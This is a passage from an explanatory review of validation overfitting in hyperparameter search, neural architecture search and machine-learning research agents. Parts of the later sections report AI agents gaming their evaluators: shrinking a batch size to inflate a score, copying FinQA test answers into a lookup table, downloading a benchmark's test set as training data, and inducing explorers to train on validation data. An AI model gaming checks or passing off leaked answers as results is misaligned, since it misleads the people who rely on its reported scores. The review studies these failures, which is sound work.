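| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of one holdout set | 0.62 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| Area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

Log loss penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Elastic net is a simple linear model, while CatBoost combines many decision trees and has many more settings for the search to adjust. Of the three metrics, accuracy had the lowest odds of overtuning, but when a search on accuracy did overtune, it tended to lose a larger share of its improvement. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect leveled off well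 before the 500th configuration. Schneider and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and their statistical model does not account for interactions between the conditions.

More data and repeated cross-validation are the most dependable remedies, but more data may be unavailable, and repeated cross-validation requires 25 training runs per configuration. Stopping the search early takes less computation. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that ends a Bayesian search when the likely remaining improvement is smaller than the noise in the score. The rule reduced overtuning, but the final test result was worse nearly as often as it was better, because some searches stopped before they reached a good configuration.

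Another remedy is reshuffling, or drawing a new split between training and validation data for every configuration. Across all conditions, it made overtuning slightly more common, but with a single holdout set and AUC as the metric, it cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter. The chosen configuration also came 0.6 points closer, on a 100-point AUC scale, to the best one the search had tried. In the same runs, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting by 5.5 points. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since scoring candidates on separate samples increases selection bias. Schneider and colleagues attribute the better choices to a hedging effect. With one fixed split, chance can favor a whole group of similar, poor configurations, whereas with new splits it affects each configuration separately. A developer who reshuffles may therefore get a better model but a validation score that overstates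 its performance more.

Setting aside extra data just for the final choice has worked less well. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque (2018) tried this while tuning one type of classifier on 118 data sets, and the final models got worse because the search had less data. They also describe Ng's (1997) proposal to choose a configuration somewhat below the top of the validation ranking. This helped on very noisy artificial data but was too cautious when there was less noise.

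### Searches that learn from validation scores

Random search can overfit the validation set only when it chooses the final configuration. Bayesian optimization may also overfit during the search, because it uses earlier validation scores to propose new configurations. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) separated these two effects on 64 data sets in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their search assembled pipelines that fill in missing values, rescale and select features, and apply one of 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods. They ran random search and Bayesian optimization 100 times each on every data set, with 250 configurations per run.

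They isolated the effect of adaptation by averaging the gap between validation and test performance over all configurations proposed at a given step, whether or not they were later selected, so that selection couldn't influence the average. This average should stay near zero throughout a random search but grow when an optimizer adapts to the validation set. On a data set about adults' incomes, the average gap under Bayesian optimization grew to about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy with a holdout set and about 0.5 with ten-fold cross-validation. The configurations finally selected had larger gaps, of 2.2 and 1.3 points respectively, because selection added to the effect of adaptation.

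The growth was statistically significant on 25 of 29 data sets with two classes, 16 of 19 with more than two, and 3 of 16 regression data sets. The effect was weaker with more classes, as the theory of test-set reuse by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt predicts. With a holdout set, the selected configuration's validation accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 points for two classes and 2.9 points for more than two. The median was 2.3 points in both groups, so a minority of data sets with large gaps raised the averages.

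A larger validation set protected random search more than it protected Bayesian optimization, which adapts to the scores. On the income data, the gap for the configurations Bayesian optimization selected was 1.1 times the gap for random search when both used 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times when both used 5,000. Bayesian optimization still found configurations that did better on the test set. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that two Bayesian optimizers overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less when they did.

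Fabris and Freitas (2019) got a different result in an earlier study, which ran Auto-sklearn, a program that builds and tunes pipelines automatically, on 17 data sets. As Schneider and colleagues summarize the results, validation scores were often too high on data sets of about 1,000 cases or fewer, but the size of the error did not correlate significantly with the number of search steps. Schröder and colleagues point out that the study had only one run per data set and that Auto-sklearn combines several good configurations into an ensemble, which reduces overfitting. The small number of runs is probably enough to explain the disagreement. With 500 validation cases and an accuracy of 87 percent, a single validation score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so an average drift of 0.8 points would be very hard to detect without many repetitions.

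### Fifty million hyperparameters and 50 validation images

Most of these searches adjust a handful of settings, which limits how closely they can fit the validation data. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) removed that limit. Its method estimates how the trained weights would respond to a small change in each hyperparameter, and uses this to calculate which changes would lower the validation error. One step can adjust millions of hyperparameters. It also extracts far more information from the validation set than a single score would, because it calculates which way to move every hyperparameter.

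One experiment tested the optimizer's power with only 50 training images and 50 validation images. Every weight in the network had its own weight-decay setting, which controls how strongly training pulls that weight toward zero. For AlexNet, an image classifier, this meant more than 50 million hyperparameters. Accuracy reached 100 percent on both the training and validation images but was significantly lower on the test images. The same happened with a linear classifier. With so many settings to adjust, the optimizer could fit the validation images as if they were a second training set, so a perfect validation score was no longer evidence of good performance on new images.

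This was a deliberately extreme case, and having many hyperparameters is not harmful in itself. Lorraine and colleagues also tuned an older type of language model on a standard collection of text, first with 7 hyperparameters and then with about 1.7 million. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Moving to the larger set improved validation perplexity by 1.04, from 69.22 to 68.18, and test perplexity by a quarter as much, from 66.40 to 66.14.

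The right amount of validation data also depends on how many hyperparameters the search tunes. On images of handwritten digits, Lorraine and colleagues found that reserving the usual 10 percent or so of the data for validation worked well with a single weight-decay setting. With a separate setting for each weight, the search needed a much larger share, and the final model had to be retrained on all the data to make up for the smaller training set.

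## Experiments on neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture specifies which operation each layer performs and which layers it takes its input from. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture. To keep the number of options manageable, most searches design only a small block of operations, called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it.

The search has to solve two problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem is to train the weights w of an architecture α on training data. The outer problem is to find the architecture whose trained weights do best on validation data:

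choose α to minimize L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α).

L_val and L_train are the losses (measures of error) on the validation and training sets. Solving the inner problem properly requires training every candidate from scratch, which took 32,000 GPU hours in one early search. Later methods use less compute because they estimate how well each architecture would do instead of training it fully.

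Researchers use "overfitting" for three different failures of neural architecture search. A search can fit chance features of the validation images, exploit errors in the low-compute estimate of an architecture's performance, or find an architecture that performs well on one benchmark but few others.

### Fitting the validation images

Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether stronger search algorithms overfit more. They built a search space of 208,537 distinct architectures, small enough to evaluate in full, and recorded each architecture's validation and test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

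Two of the algorithms were evolutionary, which means they keep a population of networks and recombine and mutate the better ones. Local search, which is much simpler, starts from a random network, goes through its positions in random order, keeps the best option at each, and then restarts from another random network. The searches optimized for both high accuracy and low compute use, so the score was the hypervolume, which grows as a search finds better trade-offs between the two.

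The more advanced evolutionary algorithm had the highest validation accuracy and local search the second highest until about 700 evaluations, after which the differences were no longer statistically significant. Local search had higher test accuracy than both evolutionary algorithms between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, but by 100,000 evaluations there was again no significant difference. Den Ottelander and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary algorithms overfitted the validation set more because they searched better.

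The stronger algorithms' lead over a simple method came from fitting noise, since it disappeared on new images from the same source. The effect was mild, as these algorithms kept most of their gain over random search, which remained clearly the worst on test images. The experiment could not reveal errors in the low-compute estimate, because both the validation and test scores used weights from one large shared network.

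For *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) trained each of 15,625 architectures on three image datasets and published all the results, so that others could test search algorithms without training anything. Validation and test accuracy correlate closely across all the architectures but much less among the best ones. A successful search ends among the best ones, where real differences in accuracy are small compared with the noise.

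### How DARTS collapses

Errors in the low-compute estimate have caused much larger failures. The best-known case is DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search), which reduced the compute needed for a search to about that of training a single network.

At each connection in the cell, DARTS runs all the candidate operations at once. These include convolutions, which apply small learned filters to an image, and the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. DARTS adds up the results, giving operation o the share

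p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′),

where the sum runs over all candidate operations. The shares are positive and add up to one. A choice between separate operations has become a set of continuous numbers, the α values, and gradient descent can adjust these gradually. DARTS alternates between two kinds of steps. One changes the network's weights to reduce the training loss, and the other changes the α values to reduce the validation loss. At the end, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares and discards the rest. Developers then stack the resulting cell into a larger network and train it from scratch.

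The validation loss that guides the search measures a mixture of all the candidate operations, whose weights were trained together. The final network contains only the selected operations, usually has more cells, and uses its own weights.

When the search runs for long, DARTS tends to select skip connections almost everywhere. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) attributes this collapse to overfitting. At first the weights fit both the training and validation images poorly, and the weights and the architecture improve together. Then the weights begin to overfit the training images. In the paper's experiments, training accuracy reached 99 percent, while validation accuracy was 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and 60 percent on CIFAR-100. On validation images, the first cells now produce more useful features than the last ones, so the search lowers the validation loss by adding skip connections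 to the last cells, which pass the early features along. Because DARTS uses the same design for every cell, the skip connections spread to the early cells too. Skip connections have no weights to train, so the final network is effectively shallow and performs poorly. When cells at different depths were allowed different designs, the first cells came out mostly as convolutions and the last ones had many skip connections, as this explanation predicts.

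Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, tracked the collapse on smaller search spaces. One had only 81 architectures, and they had evaluated all of them in advance. DARTS came close to the best one, but from about the 40th pass through the data its selections got worse on test images, while the search network's validation error did not rise. In another space, the only alternative to a convolution was an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in one of its cells. The explanation in *DARTS+* doesn't cover this result, because noise carries no features forward.

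Zela and colleagues point to the final step, which turns the mixture into separate operations. This step can greatly reduce accuracy if the validation loss rises steeply as the α values move away from where the search left them. They measured this steepness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Across 24 architectures from one search space, the eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error. They also tested a rule that stops the search when the eigenvalue rises quickly, which reduced the average test error in all 12 combinations of search space and data set. In the space with the noise operation, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.95 to 4.17 percent.

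Other researchers dispute the cause. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) repeated the eigenvalue measurement with seven random seeds, saw no obvious collapse, and concluded that the rule also rejects good architectures. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that skip connections have a built-in advantage over the other operations, and adds an extra skip connection to the search network to cancel it. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) suggests that a search network of eight cells is too shallow to show where skip connections belong. But *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) found that a deeper search network made the problem worse. In the worst case, all 16 operations became skip connections. Replacing the validation loss with a different score prevented this.

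Zela and colleagues describe the α values as overfitting the validation set, but results from Dong and Yang suggest that the collapse is evaluator exploitation, because repairing the evaluator removes the apparent gain. On Dong and Yang's benchmark, DARTS always ended with a cell made entirely of skip connections. After ordinary training, this network classified 54.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.7 percent for networks found by random search. It also reached only 39.8 percent on the validation images, where random search reached 90.9 percent. Training the selected network and scoring it on the same validation images would therefore have exposed the failure without fresh images. This is evaluator exploitation even though the search was only following a gradient. Dong and Yang add that the original settings of DARTS may not suit their search space.

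A search can also influence the low-compute estimate used to score architectures. In ENAS, a small controller network proposes architectures that all use one set of shared weights. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (Adam and Lorraine, 2019) found that a trained controller's proposals seemed to score better than random ones. But a trained controller proposes a narrower range of architectures, so the shared weights have to suit fewer of them and can fit each one better. The proposals could therefore score higher even if they were no better than random ones. The controller's internal state was also the same after 100 different proposals, so it kept no record of the earlier choices within each one. This case is hard to classify as either evaluator exploitation or evaluator tampering, because the search changed part of its evaluator by running as designed.

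### Specialization to CIFAR-10

For years, most architecture searches used CIFAR-10. In *Neural Architecture Refinement*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested whether an architecture found on CIFAR-10 would also do well on a different image task. They compared a network from a CIFAR-10 search with ResNet-20, a standard hand-designed network, which they widened to make the comparison fair. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on a large collection of faces. The last three rows give accuracy on standard face-recognition tests.

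| Accuracy in percent | Searched network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 94.15 |
| LFW | 97.85 | 98.36 |
| CFP-FP | 88.97 | 89.99 |
| AgeDB30 | 86.33 | 88.28 |

Sampling error on 10,000 test images is too small to explain the searched network's lead on CIFAR-10. The gain did not carry over to face recognition, which makes this benchmark specialization. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of networks, with no measure of variation between training runs, and because face recognition is very different from sorting photographs into ten classes.

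Search methods, like architectures, can specialize to the dataset they are tuned on. Zela and colleagues compared DARTS with a version that uses stronger regularization, which limits how closely the weights fit the training data. On CIFAR-10, where researchers had developed and tuned DARTS, the two methods had nearly equal test errors of 2.91 and 2.95 percent. On CIFAR-100, with the same search space, DARTS had a test error of 20.6 percent and the regularized version had 18.0 percent. The researchers' tuning of DARTS on CIFAR-10 was part of the outer search.

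Dong and Yang worried that their own benchmark would encourage metric gaming. Since anyone can look up the best of the 15,625 architectures, a researcher could design an algorithm specifically to find it. For example, ResNet is the best architecture of its size on CIFAR-10, so a rule limiting the number of residual (skip) connections would improve the results there without making the algorithm better elsewhere. They therefore ask users not to regularize specific operations, to use the published accuracies instead of retraining with better settings, and to report several runs. One of the two stopping rules in *DARTS+* halts the search when a cell contains two skip connections. This is a sensible fix for DARTS, but on this benchmark it would be hard to distinguish from the rules Dong and Yang warn against.

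### How much of the gain came from searching

A network found by architecture search can be accurate on every test even if the search method is not the reason. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran random search with the same search space as DARTS and a similar amount of computation. Earlier papers had compared their methods with only 1 to 24 random architectures. Li and Talwalkar trained shared weights, used them to score many random architectures, and fully trained those that scored best.

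On CIFAR-10, random search had an average test error of 2.85 percent, against 2.78 percent for Li and Talwalkar's own run of DARTS. On Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS 55.9 (lower is better). A second random search with new seeds reached only 56.5, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced search methods and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

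Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker baseline, the average random architecture with no selection at all. For each of eight methods, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, with the same training recipe. They measured

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched − accuracy of random) / accuracy of random.

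On CIFAR-10, where developers had tuned the methods, seven of the eight methods beat the average random architecture, though by less than 0.8 percent. On four other image datasets, 12 of the 32 results were below the random average.

The training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. On CIFAR-10, the best method improved on random architectures by 0.69 percentage points, while changing from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate one added more than 3 points to the accuracy of random architectures. Architectures in the DARTS search space also differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, and all scored between 96.2 and 97.6 percent. Even replacing the available operations with deliberately inferior ones lowered the average by only 0.18 points.

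Wrongly crediting a gain to automated search is not metric gaming, because the final networks really are more accurate. But anyone using such results to show what automated search can achieve would be measuring the skill of the people who designed the search space and the training recipe. The finding doesn't apply to every search space. Den Ottelander and colleagues found that random search did much worse than the alternatives in an experiment where good solutions, meaning accurate networks that needed little computation, were rare.

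### Language models as architecture designers

Since 2025, many searches have used a language model to propose architectures, and some still rely on the older benchmarks. *LM-Searcher* (2025) and *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) both report results on NAS-Bench-201. That benchmark leaves little room to distinguish good methods, because on CIFAR-10 test images random search reached 93.70 percent accuracy, *LM-Searcher* reaches 94.20, and the best architecture in the benchmark reaches 94.37. The benchmark's results have also been public since 2020, so a language model may have seen them in training. However, when *LM-Searcher* scrambled which scores belonged to which architectures in the model's input, the search results got much worse, so the model was using the scores it received and not relying on recall alone.

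A language model's knowledge does not always improve the search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) tested a search that repeatedly swaps one module of a network for another. The search scored 29.98 when the language model chose where to make the swap and picked the new module from a random shortlist of eight, and 35.58 when both choices were random. This was a single comparison over 100 architectures with only one type of edit, but it suggests that random baselines are still necessary.

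*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) is the most informative recent test because it separates the language model's design work from the search. The language model first proposes complete networks. It then divides the best one into slots, each with several alternative modules, and an ordinary algorithm searches the combinations. In these search spaces, random search and an evolutionary algorithm each won on three of six tasks. The choice of space made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. On a task of classifying tiled photographs, random search had a test error of 11.3 percent after 160 evaluations in the language model's space, but 69.1 percent after 1,000 evaluations in an earlier, more open-ended space.

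The training recipe mattered less in Jeong and colleagues' experiments than in Yang and colleagues'. Jeong and colleagues took the language model's first architecture for each task and used 160 evaluations to tune only its recipe. This helped on all six tasks, but searching over architectures and recipes together helped far more on five of them. On the tiled photographs, tuning the recipe reduced the error from 69.6 to 57.2 percent, while the joint search reduced it to 11.2 percent. The two groups' results probably differ because the DARTS search space contains almost no bad architectures, while a language model's first attempt at an unfamiliar task can be very bad.

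Validation gains still sometimes failed to carry over to the test set. On a language task, searching the slots reduced the median validation error over ten runs from 7.47 to 6.92 percent, but the average test error rose from 1.64 to 2.10 percent. The search probably did more than fit noise. Validation errors were several times as high as test errors, which suggests that the two sets differ systematically. If they do, the search may have specialized to the validation data.

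Jeong and colleagues disguised seven of their 17 tasks to limit the language model's use of remembered solutions. For these tasks, they gave it only a placeholder name and basic technical details, though it could inspect the data. It correctly identified the subject of only one, which involved chess positions. The full method beat all published results on three of the seven disguised tasks and eight of the ten others. Familiarity could explain part of this difference, but the disguised tasks also had a tougher baseline because it was the best result from a larger group of methods.

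A language model that edits training code has more ways to raise a score than a program choosing from a list of operations. In *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), a team of language-model agents redesigned a recommendation model that Google uses in production. In one session, the agents reduced the batch size, the number of examples the model processes at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The score went up but the model was no better, because it has to pick the right item for each user from the items in the batch, and a smaller batch gives it fewer wrong answers to reject. People noticed the problem and undid the change. This is evaluator exploitation through a setting the agents were allowed to change, and scoring every version against the same number of wrong answers would have removed the gain. When Pan and colleagues shortened the training runs, the agents also consistently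 favored extremely high learning rates, which improve the score quickly but may not be best for a full run.

In the main session, the agents completed 41 experiments in about two days and improved the offline ranking score by 20 percent. Pan and colleagues then tested the winning model on live users, and user satisfaction was 3.77 percent higher than with the existing model. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the offline gain was real. But the new model still did better in the live test, which the agents had not optimized against.

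## Experiments on machine-learning research agents

A machine-learning research agent uses a language model to write programs that train other models. It runs each program, scores the result on validation data and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Each candidate is a whole training program, so the agent can change the data preparation, the model, the training recipe and, in some designs, the code that computes the score. In early experiments with these agents, validation scores kept rising after test scores had stopped. The researchers blamed overfitting, but a later experiment suggests that unreliable scoring was the main cause.

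### Programs that report their own scores

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran machine-learning research agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench. This benchmark is made from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent earns a medal on a task if its final program's test score would have ranked high enough among the original competitors. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per task.

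A run begins with a few draft programs. Each program trains a model, estimates its performance by five-fold cross-validation, prints the estimate and saves predictions for the test cases. A second language model extracts the score from the printed output. The search then selects an earlier program, and the first language model improves it, fixes its bugs or merges it with another. Greedy search always selects the program with the best score. Toledo and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search and Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores branches it has rarely tried. When time runs out, the agent submits the program with the highest validation score.

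These searches had no common evaluator. Each program contained its own scoring code and split the data itself. The language model's prompts included an instruction to keep the evaluation consistent, but nothing enforced it.

### Choosing the final program by its test score

To measure how much relying on validation scores hurt the agents' results, Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with test scores, which a real agent would never see. In one condition, the agents searched using validation scores as usual, and test scores were used only to choose which of the resulting programs to submit. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Without this change, the best agent won a medal in about 47 percent of its runs.

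When test scores also guided the search, the total improvement was 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. For tree search and evolutionary search, choosing the final program by test score accounted for all of the improvement. These two searches therefore found strong programs using validation scores, but choosing the final program by validation score often missed the strongest one.

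Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better final choice could have gained, because the same test scores were used both to pick the winner and to grade it. In the earlier example of 100 equally good pipelines, choosing by test score would appear to gain 11.5 points over choosing by validation score. Kaggle's test sets usually have more than 100 cases, so this bias is probably smaller here, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from the bias and how much from poor validation scores.

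Longer runs give better evidence of overtuning. Toledo and colleagues extended the search to 90 hours, with ten runs per task. The tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. A greedy agent that used the same prompts peaked at about 53 percent and then declined too, even though validation results kept improving throughout for both agents.

### Taking the scoring away from the agents

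Many of the same researchers then built an agent whose programs never report their own scores (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026, *AIRA2*). They divide the labeled data into three parts before the search begins and use the same division for every program and run.

The agent trains its models on 80 percent of the data and can see the labels. Another 10 percent is the search set. The orchestrator, the software that runs the search, scores each program on this set in a separate container, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The remaining 10 percent is the selection set, which does not affect the search. After the search ends, the orchestrator uses it to choose the final program. The competition's test data are used only for the reported results.

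Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent with and without this protocol on 30 Kaggle competitions, running it for up to 72 hours on eight GPUs. Without the protocol, programs made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the experiments by Toledo and colleagues. The main measure was percentile rank, where 100 means the agent would have come first in the competition and 0 means it would have come last.

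| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Medal rate with the protocol, percent | 38.9 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Medal rate without it, percent | 29.7 | 46.5 | 47.5 |

By these figures, the protocol added 15.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4 instead and doesn't explain the discrepancy. One pair may be an average over runs and the other an average over competitions. These would differ if some competitions had more runs than others, which is possible because the medal rates are consistent with 90 runs with the protocol and 101 without it. Both pairs support the same conclusion, because the standard error of the difference between runs with and without the protocol is only about 5.5 points.

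The evidence that performance gets worse without the protocol is weaker. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write in one place that performance peaks early and then degrades, and in another that it stagnates. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard error of about 4 points, and the medal rate rose slightly over the same period. The table does show that two more days of computing gained the agent another 4.2 percentile points with the protocol and almost nothing without it. Each competition had only about three runs per condition, which Toledo and colleagues had warned may be too few to rank agents reliably.

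### Noise, memorization and a broken scoring function

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier declines and that the agents had not memorized their validation data. They argue that if an agent were adapting to the search set, choosing the final program by its search-set score would give worse test results as the search continued. Instead, test results improved throughout, and choosing by the untouched selection set was hardly any better. The remaining gap to an ideal choice by test score was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. They add that memorization could still become a problem with more compute.

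This argument does not rule out noise fitting in the earlier searches, because a program that wins through a lucky split has also gained its score by fitting noise. Programs that make their own splits each get a separate draw of luck, which increases selection bias, as in the earlier example of 100 pipelines. The experiment therefore suggests that the fixed search set kept noise fitting small.

Some of what the paper counts as noise came from faulty code rather than luck. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they judged them equal, one program reported a perfect score of 0.0 on the competition's metric, log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. The program was supposed to convert the three possible outcomes to the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and a comment in its code described it as doing so, but it produced the names of the outcomes as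 text. The scoring function could match only numbers, so it returned 0.0 whatever the model had predicted. The search treated this program as its best candidate, and no later program could beat its score.

New data would not have exposed the error, because the function would have returned 0.0 on any cases. An independent scorer would have exposed it, so it counts as evaluator exploitation under the check used here. The case is unusual because the candidate program had created the flaw in the evaluator, apparently by accident. The search usually eliminates programs with bugs that lower their scores, but a program with a bug that raises its score survives and can take over the search.

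The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing luck and how much from removing bugs, because the version without the protocol lacked the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate selection set. The selection set apparently mattered little, but the effects of the other three can't be separated. The protocol also led by 16.5 percentile points after only three hours, before a long search had time to adapt to its data. This is evidence against gradual memorization, but it fits several other explanations. Broken scoring code could hold back an agent from the start, as could the extra training runs that cross-validation requires. Testing outside scoring with a new split for every program, and self-reported scores on a fixed split, would help separate these causes. *ScienceFlow*, published five months later, still describes the original finding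 as a validation-to-test gap that can misdirect the search (*ScienceFlow*, 2026).

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also supports the view that the gap between validation and test improvement is modest when agents don't control the scoring. It compared six agents, including the tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues, on 18 research tasks. All the agents used the same language model, and a shared framework ran the experiments and kept the test data out of reach. Over 324 runs of 100 steps each, the average gap per agent was 0.025 to 0.045, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's metric. That was 13 to 30 percent of the agent's average test improvement, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The gap did not correlate significantly with how well a run ended. These gaps are absolute differences, so they also include runs that did better on the test data than on the validation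 data. The study had no condition in which agents reported their own scores, so it can't show how much gaming the framework prevented.

### Answers from the internet

Hidden labels protect an evaluator only if the agent can't find the same labels elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. The agent beat the best published result on 11 of them. After reading the code of all its solutions, the researchers raised concerns about five of those 11.

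The most serious case involved FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the answers to the test questions and put them in a lookup table. It had also trained a language model, but used it only for questions missing from the table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published system. In all three runs that beat the record on a task about pronouns, the agent downloaded extra training data that turned out to be the benchmark's test set.

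The other three cases are less clear. On a programming task, the agent chose a pretrained model that had probably seen the benchmark or similar problems in training. On two tasks about pairs of sentences, it chose models that other developers had already trained for nearly the same purpose. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't count this as leakage, but they credit the choice of model rather than any new method. The six clean results came mainly from tasks where the agent trained models from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

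The lookup table is evaluator tampering, because the program reads the answers. It would lose its advantage on new questions, but it would also have scored perfectly on a selection set drawn from the same public data. People found it by reading the code. No one had told the agent to cheat, and the search kept the result solely because the score rose.

### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

A search result that fits the peculiarities of its validation data should be hard to describe briefly, because the description would have to include those peculiarities. Bertran and colleagues, whose bounds for short descriptions appeared earlier, tested this idea with agents that used the language model Claude Opus on eight datasets covering tables, images and text. Most of the validation sets contained between 5,000 and 50,000 cases.

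An explorer agent edited a training program and received only a validation score for each version. Each time a version set a new best score, a second agent, the compressor, read the explorer's records and summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, then had to implement the strategy from this summary and the training data. It could not see the explorer's code or the validation data, and it was not allowed to tune its settings.

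The explorers produced 41 such checkpoints. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation result was, in relative terms, at most 5 percent worse than the explorer's. The three failures involved image classification. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same total. For one language-modeling strategy with about 30 non-default choices, even 16 tokens were enough, but at 8 tokens the summary omitted the batch size and other important settings, and performance dropped sharply.

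The summaries can be so short because the reproducer already has a lot of machine-learning knowledge. For example, if the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, a summary can name a well-known pretrained model, a learning rate and a batch size, and the reproducer fills in the rest. To check that the summaries mattered, Bertran and colleagues also gave reproducers an empty summary on six datasets. These reproducers only matched the explorer's first result, so the later improvements depended on the information in the summary.

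In a second experiment, the explorer received only the one-bit feedback described earlier. On held-out data from all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between very different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up without exact scores. On the five classification datasets, the final validation and held-out accuracies differed by at most 1.9 percentage points, within the margins their bound allows.

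The 5 percent criterion is lenient. For an image classifier with 94 percent accuracy, a reproducer could lose 4.7 points and still pass, so an explorer could have overfitted by two or three points without failing the test. The better evidence against overfitting is that the explorer's results on held-out data were close to its validation results on all eight datasets. However, these were familiar tasks with large validation sets. A developer who tunes an unusual pipeline on 40 contracts has much noisier scores and may need to describe choices that have no standard shorthand.

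### Why heavily reused benchmarks stayed informative

Human researchers have tuned models on the same public benchmarks for years, apparently without ruining the benchmarks. When Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two popular benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each one-point lead on the old images became, on average, a lead of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The growth of these leads is evidence against the idea that tuning to the old images caused the drop. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images were somewhat harder.

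Kaggle competitions provide similar evidence. Competitors see their scores on a public leaderboard during a competition, but a separate private test set determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that the two scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. Individual competitors can still be misled, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous forum posts about inflated public scores. They also note that Kaggle limits how often people may submit and, to some extent, the precision of the published scores.

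Human competitors on Kaggle and the agents of Toledo and colleagues worked on the same kind of problem, but Kaggle keeps the labels and computes the scores itself, while the agents' programs computed their own scores. The *AIRA2* protocol restores much of Kaggle's arrangement, using the search set as a public leaderboard. The contrast is consistent with self-scoring being the main problem, although agents and people also differ in many other ways.

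Mania and colleagues proposed the explanation from model similarity in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. It is compatible with the explanation from short descriptions, and the agent experiments don't distinguish between them, because an agent that picks from a small set of well-known methods will produce models that are both similar to one another and easy to describe.

### Exploits that fit in one sentence

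To test whether compression would fail when it should, Bertran and colleagues induced overfitting. They gave the explorers full access to the validation cases and labels and told them their only goal was to maximize the validation score. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data.

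Bertran and colleagues counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10 percent better than its held-out result. By this definition, 38 of 102 checkpoints were overfitted. Reproducers then tried to match each checkpoint from a summary of up to 128 tokens. They fell more than 5 percent short on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on 6 of the other 64.

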